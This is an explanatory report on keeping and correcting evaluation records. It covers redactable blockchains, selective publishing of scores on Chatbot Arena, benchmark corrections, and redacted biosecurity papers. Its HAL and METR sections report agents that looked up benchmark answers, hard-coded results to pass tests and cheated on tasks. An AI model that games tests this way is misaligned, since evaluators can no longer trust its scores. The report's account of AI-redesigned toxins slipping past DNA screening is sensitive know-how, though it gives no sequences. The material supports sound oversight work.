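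This version fails after one public edit. Anyone who has seen the block before and after the edit can solve 5 + 7x = 8 + 6x modulo 11 to get x = 3, and can then make edits themselves. Ateniese and colleagues showed how to avoid this by storing r only in encrypted form, with a zero-knowledge proof that it is correct, so that any number of edits can be public.

### Who holds x, and who can see an edit

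The chameleon hash does not protect readers from whoever holds the key x. In a company's private ledger, Ateniese and colleagues would give x to the central authority. In a consortium, they would split it into shares, so that members must cooperate to make an edit and none of them sees the whole key. For a public ledger like Bitcoin, they suggested sharing x among all the miners or among a few large ones. Sharing it among all of them becomes slow with more than about 200 miners. At the time, seven mining pools controlled almost 70% of Bitcoin's computing power. They also mentioned judges and Interpol as possible editors.

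In their original design, existing miners can detect an edit by comparing the block with their old copies, but someone who joins later sees only a valid chain. A later prototype, developed with the consulting firm Accenture, leaves a permanent "scar" on an edited block. Accenture's resulting patent, *Rewritable blockchain* (Ateniese, Chiaramonte and colleagues, 2018), covers edits both with and without evidence of tampering. An evaluation record would need the scar, since otherwise the holder of x could change a score of 71 to 61 without leaving a trace in the chain.

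*Redactable Blockchain in the Permissionless Setting* (Deuber, Magri and Thyagarajan, 2019) replaced the secret key with a vote by miners. Ateniese and colleagues had dismissed voting because replacing a block would invalidate all the blocks after it. Deuber and colleagues solved this by storing a second copy of each block's hash-tree root, which they call the old state. Anyone can propose a replacement block. Miners vote for it by including the hash of the proposal in the blocks they create, and if it gets enough votes within a set period, nodes swap the blocks. The ordinary link to the next block then breaks, but the link through the old state still holds. A node that finds a broken link checks the old state and counts the votes, so every edit is visible and anyone can verify that the miners approved it. In a test chain of 50,000 blocks with 5,000 edits, this added less than 3% to the time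 needed to check the chain.

A vote protects the record better than a key holder does, but it handles hazards poorly because the content stays readable while the miners vote, and the proposal reveals which block contains it. Matzutt, Ahlrichs and colleagues (2022), in *Moderation Framework for the Swift and Transparent Removal of Illicit Blockchain Content*, tried to make removal both quick and visible. Even so, someone must first recognise the content as harmful, and by then it is already in the ledger.

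### Keeping content out, or destroying the key

A simpler approach is to put only a salted hash in the ledger and keep the document elsewhere. If the owner later deletes the document and the salt, the ledger still holds a short string, but nobody can link it to the document. The EDPB recommends this approach, though it treats the hash as personal data and considers an unsalted one inadequate. Ateniese and colleagues object that someone then has to protect the document outside the ledger, and that anyone who keeps a copy can still prove that it was recorded. If the salt is secret, that person would need the salt too.

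Alternatively, the owner can encrypt the document, put the encrypted text in the ledger and later destroy the key. The document can't be lost while the ledger and the key exist. But the EDPB warns that the text can still be read if someone breaks the encryption or the key has already leaked, and it expects even the best encryption to become obsolete if a ledger lasts indefinitely. A hash is safer in this respect because a 32-byte string can't contain a 50-page transcript. A future attacker could at most confirm a guess about what the transcript said.

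The salted hash is therefore the better choice for dangerous evaluation results, but once the developer has deleted a transcript and its salt, nobody can check whether the panel judged it fairly. The developer could also get rid of an embarrassing transcript by calling it hazardous. A regulator with its own copy could prevent this, but that copy would create a second place from which someone might steal the transcript.

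None of these methods deletes copies that people have already made. A node operator can keep the old version of an edited block, and a reader can save a decrypted file before the key disappears. Ateniese and colleagues concede that information cannot be removed from a widely distributed database, and say that they aim to let law-abiding node operators comply with regulations. Partial deletion still helps a person whose home address is in the ledger, because fewer strangers will come across it. It helps much less if the entry describes how to make a virus more dangerous, since an attacker may need only one saved copy.

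## Public AI leaderboards: hidden tests, corrections and withdrawn scores

Developers have been able to test many versions of a model on public AI leaderboards, which rank models by their test scores, and drop the worse scores. Bitcoin's ledger has the opposite problem, because nobody can remove a file from it, however harmful. Leaderboards also provide good evidence about errors, since their operators keep having to correct published scores.

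The best-known leaderboard is Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023. A visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The organisers, called LMArena in 2025 and now Arena, turn the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model. This statistical method, also used to rank sports teams, accounts for the strength of each opponent. A model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of the votes between them.

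### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied about 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models. It found that some developers tested several unreleased versions of a model at once under code names. Arena published scores only for versions that the developer later released. To work out who owned the anonymous models, the researchers collected about 5,800 contests between January and March 2025, including the models' answers about their own identity. They counted 27 private models from Meta in March alone, just before it released Llama 4, and ten from Google over the three months. Another 16 Meta models on Arena's separate image leaderboard brought the company's total to 43.

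Nobody outside Meta and Arena knows what those models scored, so the researchers ran their own experiment. Several of them work at Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard. Cohere submitted two identical copies of one model under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

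LMArena objected that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped, so the difference in their scores was ordinary noise. That is true, but a developer can still benefit from the noise by publishing only the higher score.

### Why the best of many scores is too high

Suppose a model's true score is 1200 and each test result is 10 points too high or too low with equal chance. A developer that tests the model once publishes 1190 or 1210, which averages 1200. If it tests the model twice and publishes the better result, it publishes 1210 unless both results are low, which happens one time in four. The average is then 3/4 × 1210 + 1/4 × 1190 = 1205, even though the model hasn't improved. With n tests, the average is 1210 − 20/2^n, which is 1207.5 for three tests and almost exactly 1210 for ten.

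Real errors are closer to a bell curve, which has no fixed maximum, so the gain keeps growing, but at a slowing rate. The gain is proportional to the standard deviation, σ, a measure of how widely the scores spread. The margins of error in Cohere's experiment were about 21 points either way, which corresponds to a σ of about 11.

| Versions tested | Expected gain from publishing the best | Gain if σ is 11 points |
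|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56σ | 6 |
| 5 | 1.16σ | 13 |
| 10 | 1.54σ | 17 |
| 27 | 2.00σ | 22 |
| 50 | 2.25σ | 25 |

The dispute over the size of the effect is mostly about σ, the standard deviation of the versions' scores. Singh and colleagues write in one place that testing ten versions raised the best score in their simulation by about 100 points, and in another that testing 20 raised it by about 50. On a bell curve, the first result requires a σ of about 65 and the second about 27. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* estimates a gain of only 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, which implies a σ of about 5. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note supporting LMArena's side, fairly objects that Singh and colleagues' result depended entirely on the spread they had chosen.

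LMArena's number is the better estimate of pure luck, because noise shrinks as votes accumulate. But a developer with 27 private models is testing versions that differ, so their scores spread more widely, and part of the gain comes from finding a version that voters prefer. LMArena considers this a useful service to developers and the public, and it is if the developer releases the version it tested. Meta had not done so with Llama 4. Willison (2025) quotes LMArena's statement that Meta should have made it clearer that the version on the leaderboard was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena published more than 2,000 of that version's contests, added the public version to the leaderboard and tightened its policy.

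LMArena also argued that new votes soon dilute any luck in a score. If a developer chooses its best version after 2,000 votes and those votes still count, another 2,000 will halve the lucky part of the score, and 18,000 more instead of 2,000 will cut it to a tenth. This argument works well for a leaderboard that collects votes continuously, although companies advertise the score they have on launch day. It doesn't work for a dangerous-capability test, where the testers run their questions a few times and stop. A developer that wants to look safe may publish the lowest of its runs, and that score will be too low for the same reason that the chosen version's leaderboard score is too high.

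### What Arena changed

Singh and colleagues' first recommendation was that Arena permanently publish every score, including those of private versions, and allow no retractions. They accepted that developers have good reasons to test anonymously before a release, but wanted a public limit on the number of versions, for example three at a time. They also found that Arena had quietly stopped showing 205 models to voters, while its official list of retired models named only 47.

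LMArena replied that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could use it, and that it had helped Cohere itself test nine such models since January 2025. It promised to mark retired models clearly. If a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, LMArena would also label the score provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site added a "preliminary" label on 18 September 2025 for any model tested anonymously before release. The label stays until the model has enough new votes.

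Arena has since committed not to stop testing a public model once it begins, and to publish the score whatever the result. A developer that wants a score on the leaderboard before release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. But *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), Arena's policy as of April 2026, and the later *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* both still let a developer test several private versions and withdraw one during the test. Arena shares the results of these private tests only with the developer.

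Cryptographic commitments could give both sides most of what they want. Before voting on a private model began, Arena would log a salted hash of the developer's name, the model's code name and the test settings. When the developer released one version, Arena would open the entries for every version the developer had tested and add their scores to the log. Developers would stay anonymous until launch, and readers would then learn, for example, that the released model was the best of 27. Arena would have to hold the salts needed to open the entries, because a developer with 26 worse scores would have little reason to reveal them.

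### Publishing whole transcripts

Readers can't tell from scores alone how a model reached its answers. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) published the full transcripts as well as the scores. Their leaderboard, known as HAL, tests agents, which are models that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks. They ran nine models on nine benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, in coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or less than two dollars each, and produced 2.5 billion tokens (word fragments) of model calls.

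The researchers searched transcripts from four of the benchmarks with Docent, a tool that uses language models to look for specified behaviour, and checked samples by hand. In eight cases on a web-research benchmark, an agent had found the benchmark's answers online. On science benchmarks, some agents wrote plausible results directly into their code to pass the tests. Other agents booked flights with the wrong credit card. An ordinary score would give both that mistake and a harmless failure a zero.

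The transcripts also revealed that the official software for TAU-bench, a customer-service benchmark, included an agent whose instructions contained examples from the test. Kapoor and colleagues discovered this only after paying for the runs, and they threw out that agent's results.

HAL's team made these discoveries, but published transcripts have also helped outside readers. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, read hundreds of public transcripts and compared their findings with reports from several evaluation groups. One of their examples comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs. In 2025, researchers reported on the benchmark's public issue page that agents could look up the correct repair in a project's later history.

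Princeton University's SAgE team encrypts the transcripts on its *HAL* website, which now counts 26,597 runs, and provides a decryption script that anyone can download. The encryption is meant to keep the test answers away from programs that copy web pages automatically, because a future model trained on those pages could recite the answers. An agent that can run a script could also decrypt the files, so the barrier is modest and would be useless for a transcript about growing a virus. Kirgis and colleagues recommend redaction and controlled access for developers who worry about trade secrets, privacy or leaked answers.

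### Wrong scores and what became of them

Kirgis and colleagues then checked the 50 airline tasks in TAU-bench and found faults in 25. In nine, the official answer contradicted the airline policy the agent had to follow. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. The strict score counts a task only if the agent succeeds in all five attempts. It averaged 20.8% across 13 models on all the tasks and 40.0% on the sound ones, so the models must have passed almost none of the faulty tasks by this measure.

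That is partly because the researchers began with tasks that nearly every model failed. OpenAI took a similar approach when it audited SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 coding problems that it had released in 2024 after three experts reviewed each candidate. It examined 138 problems that one of its models did not consistently solve, found more faults and stopped reporting the score. It recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but later had to audit that too. Audits that start from failures are good at finding errors that make models look weaker than they are. In a test for dangerous abilities, those are the errors to look for first, because they make a dangerous model look safe. But such audits can miss errors that make models look more capable than they are.

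The TAU-bench correction is in a separate paper, and HAL's front page lists a top score of 56% on the same tasks without a warning. The team handled CORE-Bench better. That benchmark tests whether agents can reproduce published research, and its automatic grader had rejected some correct answers. The front page shows Claude Opus 4.5's original score of 77.8% beside the regraded 95.5%.

The mathematics benchmark FrontierMath needed larger corrections. The research organisation Epoch AI keeps most of its problems private to stop developers training on them, so few outsiders can find mistakes. According to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), the version released on 12 June 2026 corrected 135 problems and removed 12. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a repost of Epoch's announcement, adds that scores rose but rankings stayed broadly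 similar. Epoch retested some earlier models on the new version and kept a link to the old one, so readers can still check what older claims referred to.

METR (2026), a non-profit group that evaluates AI models, made a mistake in its statistics. It estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task (measured by how long a human expert needs) at which the model should succeed half the time. Its formula for the chance of success on a task of length t is:

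p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the time horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the values that best fit the test results, but its software also penalized large values of β, which made the curves too flat. If a model passes 90% of one-hour tasks, the formula gives h = 9^(1/β) hours, which is 9 hours if β is 1 but about 11.5 hours if β is 0.9. Removing the penalty cut the estimated time horizons of recent models by up to 20%. For Claude Opus 4.6, the estimate fell from about 14.5 hours to 12.

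METR's correction of 3 March 2026 is easy to follow. Its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, includes the correction in a dated list of updates, and METR's explanation has a chart of the figures before and after. The page also keeps an older series of results beside the current one. METR (2026) started the current series in January with a larger set of tasks, after removing 15 old tasks and changing 53, some of them because of scoring errors.

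A model can sometimes have two defensible scores on the same test. In July, eWeek (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a time horizon of 11.3 hours if METR counted attempts that involved cheating as failures, and over 270 hours, far beyond the test's reliable range, if it counted them as successes. A record that contained only one of these numbers would be hard to interpret without the scoring rule.

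Arena's changelog has examples of good and poor practice. In October 2026 Arena changed how it measures agents' command-line mistakes, explained what had been wrong with the old method, and promised to publish recalculated scores. Earlier that year, on 12 July, it had recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards, but that entry omits the reason and the old scores.

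### Clinical trial registries

Medicine has dealt with hidden tests for longer than AI has. Drug companies used to run several trials and publish the favourable ones, so since 2005 leading medical journals have refused to publish a trial unless its sponsor registered it by the time the first patient joined. The US National Library of Medicine runs the largest registry, ClinicalTrials.gov. Sponsors enter the main outcomes they plan to measure and can change an entry later, but the registry keeps every dated version for readers to compare. It also keeps the entry if the sponsor cancels the trial before enrolling anyone.

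These records have revealed changes to researchers' plans. Goldacre and colleagues (2019) compared 67 trials in five leading journals with their registry entries or protocols. The published papers omitted 354 planned outcomes and included 357 new ones that were not identified as new.

The registry also permits delay. US law generally requires sponsors to report results within a year of collecting the last data on the main outcome. A company still seeking approval for a drug can certify this and wait up to two more years, and the public entry shows that it has done so. For a medical device that the regulator has not yet approved or cleared, the registry normally withholds the whole entry. If approval never comes, the public may never see it. The same is true of a private model on Arena that the developer decides not to release. The drug rule is the better one to copy, because it has a deadline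 and readers know that something is missing.

Neither rule guarantees compliance. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020, *Lancet*) found that only 41% of the 4,209 trials due to report results under the law had done so on time. But they could calculate that figure because the registry listed the trials that had not reported.

### Retracted papers

Journals retract papers whose findings are unreliable, whether through fraud or honest error. The Committee on Publication Ethics, whose guidelines many journals follow, advises editors to publish a notice explaining who is retracting the paper and why. The paper normally stays online, clearly marked. In 2010 the *Lancet* retracted Andrew Wakefield's 1998 paper linking the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to autism, and readers can still download it with the word "RETRACTED" across its pages. Keeping it available lets people check what it claimed and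 why it was wrong.

Editors remove a paper's text altogether only in rare cases, such as defamation, a breach of privacy, a court order or a serious risk to health if someone acted on it. Even then, publishers usually keep the title and the authors' names, with a note about the removal.

The health exception resembles the problem of a hazardous evaluation record, but a prominent warning removes much of the danger from false medical advice. The same warning on a transcript with accurate advice on growing a virus would not make it less dangerous, and might draw attention to it.

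### How an evaluation log should handle mistakes

When the testers in the invented virus evaluation add an entry correcting the model's score from 71 to 67, they should include the version of the scoring rule and rescore any other model that took the same test. Otherwise a later model correctly scored at 69 would seem to know less than the first model, when it knows more.

The old entry can't carry a warning, because adding one would change its hash. Someone who has only that entry can therefore still prove that it is in the log. Any website or program that displays an entry should also search the log for later corrections and show them next to the old figure.

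A retraction needs more explanation than a correction. If a score is withdrawn because the test questions were in the model's training data, the notice should identify the decisions that relied on the score. The developer would then have to justify the model's release on other evidence or repeat the test with new questions. The original score should stay visible, as a retracted paper does.

The hardest case is an entry that is both dangerous and wrong. Suppose a transcript contains instructions for growing a virus, the panel marked them as correct, and a virologist later notices that one step would fail. An ordinary correction would identify the faulty step and give the right one, which would repair the instructions for anyone who wanted to use them. The public notice should therefore give only the date, the effect on the score and verdict, the name of whoever approved the withdrawal, and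 a neutral reason such as "grading error", which the log also uses for harmless mistakes.

The full explanation should go into a sealed document, with its salted hash in the log. The transcript should have been sealed from the start, but if it was public, the operator should take down the text at once and leave the hash. The developer shouldn't approve the withdrawal alone. A regulator or outside evaluator should hold the sealed explanation and transcript and confirm that the error accounts for the change in the score.

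## From the 2011 bird flu papers to a 2025 toxin study: publishing biology with parts held back

Biologists sometimes discover things that other scientists need to know but that could also help someone start an epidemic. A journal can publish such a finding without the details that make it dangerous. Somebody then has to keep those details, decide who may read them and judge when they no longer need protection. In 2011 and 2012, two journals considered withholding details of bird flu research, but no suitable body existed to manage access to them, and the journals eventually published the papers in full. Another journal withheld the gene sequence of a toxin in 2013. In 2025, *Science* published a study of toxin screening together with a permanent scheme for sharing the withheld part.

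### What the board asked two journals to remove

H5N1 is a flu virus that mostly infects birds. By the end of 2011, doctors had confirmed fewer than 600 human cases, but more than half of the patients had died. The virus did not spread easily between people. Two research teams, both funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), altered it so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, which catch flu in much the same way as humans. Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam sent his team's paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin sent his to *Nature*.

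The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, to review both papers before publication. According to NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication*, the board recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but remove the data that would let others repeat the experiments or produce the viruses by other means. The board had never made such a recommendation before. *Science* received the recommendation, which covered both the methods and the specific mutations, on 30 November 2011, according to a statement by the journal's editor, Bruce Alberts, in Bionity's *U.S. National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) recommends Science to publish*. The government announced the recommendation on 20 December.

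Butler and Ledford, in *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, describe two fears behind the request. Terrorists might use the details, and more laboratories might start working with the viruses, which would make an accidental release more likely. A list of approved readers helps with the first fear much more than the second, because accidents can happen even in reputable laboratories.

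Paul Keim, the board's acting chair, said that "the worst-case scenarios here are just enormous", according to Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire*. After hearing from specialists in flu and public health, the board judged that the possible harm from publishing the details outweighed the benefits. It wanted cuts even to Kawaoka's paper, although the virus in that study was not highly lethal.

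Opponents argued that flu researchers needed the details to work out what controls the spread of H5N1. *Should the new flu stay secret or does secrecy kill* (Zimmer, 2011) presents the virologist Vincent Racaniello's case for full publication. He pointed out that little-known scientists who take a fresh interest in a problem often do the best experiments. Such people are the least likely to be on a list of approved readers, which is a difficulty for any vetting scheme. Health officials could also use the mutations as warning signs when they tested viruses from birds. The general result was no longer secret, because Fouchier had described it at a conference in September. In Bostrom's terms, the idea hazard was already public and the board was trying to contain the data hazard.

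Fouchier's team disagreed with the board but "grudgingly agreed" to revise its paper, according to *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies*, an article from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota.

### Why nobody could share the details selectively

The board meant the details to be available to some people. The government promised to find a way to give the details to scientists with a legitimate need, and Alberts made *Science*'s cooperation depend on a written, transparent plan for doing so.

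Such a plan needed an organisation to check each applicant and deal with any who passed the details on. Flu laboratories, vaccine makers and health ministries in dozens of countries had plausible reasons to read the papers, but no organisation had the job of vetting them or wanted it at short notice. Countries with outbreaks were also unlikely to welcome an American list of who could read about their viruses. In 2011 the members of the World Health Organization (WHO) had agreed on rules for sharing flu viruses and the benefits of research on them, after Indonesia had stopped sending samples because it saw too little in return.

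Freedom-of-information law was another obstacle. If a US agency kept the full papers and passed them to approved readers, anyone could request them. The agency would have had weak grounds for refusing because the research was unclassified.

Export rules were also an obstacle. American rules exempt research that scientists publish openly, but the exemption would not have covered methods that the journals had removed, and sending those to a laboratory in Vietnam or Egypt might have required a licence. Publishing the details openly was therefore legally easier than sending them to a few dozen chosen laboratories. The Dutch government required Fouchier to obtain an export licence even to send his revised paper to *Science*, and he received one in late April 2012.

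In February 2012, the WHO brought 22 researchers and officials to Geneva to discuss the dispute. Most of them preferred to delay both papers and then publish them in full, partly because they saw no practical way to set up selective sharing soon.

NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March to review revised versions. It voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's after further clarifications. Fouchier had made it clearer that the ferrets that caught the virus through the air had not died from it. The board concluded that the revised papers would not immediately enable misuse, and that knowing the mutations might improve outbreak monitoring. On 29 March, the government also issued a policy for reviewing such research while it was still under way.

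Michael Osterholm, a board member who opposed publishing Fouchier's paper, complained in a letter that the organisers had designed the meeting to produce this outcome. The health secretary nevertheless accepted the recommendation on 20 April, according to NSABB's *U.S. Government Policies, Materials and Activities*. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, both including the methods and mutations.

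The board's reversal is weaker evidence against redaction than it seems. In 2011 the board expected that selected scientists would receive the details. By March 2012 that option had mostly disappeared, so a member who wanted flu researchers to know the mutations had to vote to publish them.

### A toxin without its gene sequence

Botulinum toxin is the most poisonous substance known, and bacteria produce several types of it. In October 2013, a team led by Stephen Arnon at the California Department of Public Health reported finding a new type, the first since 1970, in a sample from a baby with botulism. The team called it type H and said that the available antitoxins could not neutralise it, according to GBH's *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin* (2014).

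Arnon's team asked the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* to publish its two papers without the toxin's gene sequence, because somebody might use the sequence to make the toxin before an antitoxin existed. The journal waived its usual requirement that authors make sequences public. Casadevall, Enquist and colleagues (2013) wrote in *Redaction of sensitive data in the publication of dual use* that they knew of no earlier life-science paper that had left something out for security reasons.

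The journal promised to add the sequence once an antitoxin was ready, but it set no date. The condition depended on the claim that existing antitoxins did not work.

Fouchier thought the team should have waited for the antitoxin and then published everything. "Why rush now?" he asked in an article by Branswell. David Hooper, the journal's deputy editor, replied that other scientists needed to know about the toxin promptly. This is a good reason to publish a redacted paper, since a doctor treating a baby with botulism benefits from the warning and doesn't need the gene sequence.

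It is less clear who decided to keep the sequence secret. According to Scientific American, the NIH, an army research institute and the office at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) that regulates dangerous germs all joined consultations before publication. Hooper said that the journal would have been uncomfortable about the redaction without the agencies' opinions. But Korch (2014) wrote in *Clarification Regarding Novel Clostridium botulinum Toxin* that official reviewers of the manuscript had not recommended withholding the sequence and had set no conditions on publication. Both accounts can be true if the agencies merely raised no objection, but then the decision was mainly the discoverers' own.

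The discoverers also had the bacterium, so other laboratories had little chance to test their claim. Any sensible vetting scheme would have admitted one sceptic, Eric Johnson of the University of Wisconsin. In a letter to the journal about the "purported" new type, Johnson (2014) said he had studied these bacteria for 30 years, in a laboratory registered to handle the most dangerous agents, and already had a plan for managing research with potential for misuse.

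In December 2014, fourteen months after the discovery, a team led by scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration made the sequence public by publishing a draft genome of the strain. In 2015, researchers from the CDC and Johnson's university reported their own tests, which showed that the toxin was less of a threat than the original papers had suggested, according to CIDRAP. It was a hybrid of two known types, A and F, and the existing antitoxin against type A neutralised it.

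The secrecy therefore protected the public from a danger that was smaller than the discoverers believed, but it also made their mistake harder to find. Giving two or three outside laboratories early access to both the bacterium and the sequence would probably have exposed the error sooner. Publishing the sequence alone in 2013 would not have been enough, because testing an antitoxin requires some of the toxin. Secrecy could hide an error in an AI evaluation in the same way if a panel overestimated a model and the developer sealed all the transcripts.

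### The gap in DNA screening

Laboratories usually order long pieces of DNA from companies that make them to a requested sequence. Many of these companies use screening software that compares each order with the sequences of known toxins and viruses. This protects against someone ordering the gene for ricin, a well-known poison, but it works only if the order resembles a sequence in the software's database.

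In October 2023, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann used freely available AI tools to redesign ricin on a computer. The new versions had different sequences but were meant to keep the protein's shape, and so perhaps its effect. The screening software let nearly all of them through. Jacob Beal, whose team at RTX BBN Technologies makes one of the screening programs, tried 10,000 altered versions of a toxin and caught almost none of them, according to The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025).

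Horvitz's team borrowed a practice from software security, where researchers report a flaw to the people who can fix it before telling the public. The team showed the results to a few trusted contacts, including some in the US government, and then worked in confidence with screening companies for ten months. It widened the test from ricin to 72 proteins (62 toxins and ten viral proteins) and generated roughly 70,000 altered versions. The companies used the results to improve their software.

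Many of the altered versions would probably not have worked as toxins, so the researchers concentrated on those whose predicted shape was close to the original. Before the update, results varied a lot between programs, and some flagged hardly any of these dangerous-looking sequences. Afterwards, the programs flagged about 97% of them on average. The remaining 3% still matters because somebody determined to get past the software could try many versions. Nobody made the proteins in this study, so these figures describe predicted danger, and it is unknown how many of the 70,000 would have been poisonous.

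Around July 2024, the team told the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group with more than 40 members in ten countries, about the flaw and the fix. The team released a preliminary paper in December 2024, and *Science* published the full paper (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) on 2 October 2025. By then the companies had used the improved software for more than a year.

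### How the IBBIS scheme works

*Science* rejected the first version of the paper because the description was too vague for others to reproduce the study. On a Microsoft Research podcast, Horvitz recalled that the peer reviewers had asked for some of the sensitive details his team had left out. Some of the advisers his team consulted said that nobody could build defences without the details, while others thought that no one should share them.

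The team then went through the material again and asked how much each part would add to what a criminal could already get from public sources. As a result, the *Science* paper contains much more than the preliminary version. The authors withheld only three kinds of material, which Tessa Alexanian, one of the paper's authors, described in the podcast:

| Tier | What an approved reader receives | Why it is sensitive |
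|---|---|---|
| 1 | The altered protein sequences | They save a criminal the work of generating them |
| 2 | The sequences with the screening results | They also reveal which sequences got through |
| 3 | The software that produced the sequences | It makes the whole method easy to repeat |

The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation in Geneva, holds this material. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes how a researcher can get access. The researcher tells IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they intend to do with the data, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. If the committee approves, the researcher signs an agreement suited to the material, which includes a promise not to disclose it, and then receives the files.

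Alexanian, the technical lead at IBBIS, says most people with a good reason should be accepted. An applicant normally needs a link to a recognisable institution, but someone without one can explain why. IBBIS gives every rejected applicant a list of reasons and invites a reply. This process is a sensible answer to Racaniello's worry about unknown scientists, though how well it works still depends on how the committee treats them.

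The arrangement has no fixed end. IBBIS can declassify material when the risk has fallen, for example because better screening has made the old sequences useless to a criminal. If IBBIS closes, another trusted organisation is meant to take over. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment of undisclosed size to pay for storage and vetting indefinitely. The endowment is modelled on Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on AI, whose funding is meant to last as long as the university does. As a rough guide, an endowment that pays out 4% a year must hold 25 times its annual costs, so a scheme that costs $100,000 a year would need $2.5 million.

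The scheme avoids several of the problems of 2012. The US Freedom of Information Act applies to federal agencies, not to a charity in Geneva. The authors also had two years to prepare, and a patch was in use before the paper came out. Export rules remain a difficulty. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes an unnamed organisation whose project closely matches this one. That organisation expected to spend staff time on every applicant and pay legal fees for user agreements and export controls.

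IBBIS is not fully independent of the study, because its technical lead is an author and Microsoft pays for the scheme. An applicant who wants to disprove the 97% figure must apply to an organisation that helped produce it. The published reasons for rejection give some protection against abuse, but a committee with no connection to the authors would be better.

IBBIS does not seem to have published how many people have applied or been turned away, so it is hard to judge whether the scheme works for people without ties to the authors. Publishing a yearly count of applications, approvals and refusals would reveal nothing dangerous.

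### Wider use in 2026

The same team used the scheme again in July 2026 for *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026). The paper tested the updated software further, withheld its supplementary data as a potential information hazard and directed readers to IBBIS. The arrangement can therefore serve more than one paper and journal. Adoption by an unconnected team would be better evidence of demand, and Alexanian said in 2025 that IBBIS was already discussing similar arrangements with other researchers.

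NTI wants developers of biological AI tools to adopt graded access more generally, with stricter checks for riskier tools. A developer can let approved users download a tool, or keep it on a server and let them send requests to it. Running a server costs more, but it lets the operator monitor how people use the tool. The people NTI interviewed gave several reasons for caution. Many journals and funders still require open data. Foreign scientists may distrust a platform run by the US government, and some researchers fear that identifying themselves could cost them funding or expose them to intimidation. University laboratories often have nobody to vet users, and researchers get less credit for running a controlled release than for publishing a free tool.

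Organizations also restrict access for reasons other than security. One small foundation in NTI's report removes the sequences of known pathogens and toxins from its datasets. It then controls access to the remaining data mainly so that the scientists who supplied it can publish or apply for patents first. Users request access by email and receive a password. The foundation has had no formal vetting because it has mostly dealt with people it already knows.

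A separate proposal would limit access to some of the data that developers use to train biological AI models. More than 100 researchers called for the limits in February 2026, according to Euronews (2026). They are concerned that models trained on detailed data about human viruses may become better at designing dangerous ones. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), published in *Science*, proposes restricting a narrow set of data about pathogens and keeping almost all other biological data open. The proposed system has five grades, numbered from 0 to 4 like the safety levels of biological laboratories, and governments would regularly reassess the restrictions.

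It is important to reassess such restrictions regularly because they can easily outlive their purpose. But graded access to training data does not help anyone check a published claim. A virologist with permission to use a restricted dataset still cannot tell whether a company's account of its own model is accurate. The same problem affects AI model reports on biological risk.

### Custody, vetting, time limits and checking

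The three cases differ most in what happened to the withheld details after the decision to redact.

| | H5N1, 2011–2012 | Botulinum toxin, 2013 | Paraphrase study, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custody | No agreed custodian | The discoverers | IBBIS |
| Vetting | None possible in time | The discoverers decided | Expert committee, with reasons for refusal |
| Time limit | None | Until an antitoxin existed | Until the risk falls |
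| Outside checks | Possible after full publication | Difficult until others had the strain | Possible for approved readers |
| Outcome | Full publication within seven months | Sequence public after 14 months | Data still restricted |

The botulinum case shows the risk of leaving withheld material with the people who made the claim. Arnon's team had an honest reason for keeping the sequence, but a company with a commercial interest in the result could have used the same arrangement to keep out a competitor or a critic, and readers of the paper would have seen no difference.

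IBBIS solves much of the custody problem, but the published description of its scheme mentions no cryptographic commitment to the withheld files. A reader who gets access in 2030 must trust that IBBIS has supplied the same files the authors used in 2025. A salted hash of each tier, printed in the paper, would let the reader check this in a few seconds and would take almost no effort to produce. The salt would have been especially important for the H5N1 mutations, because another flu laboratory might have guessed the short list and confirmed the guess against an unsalted hash.

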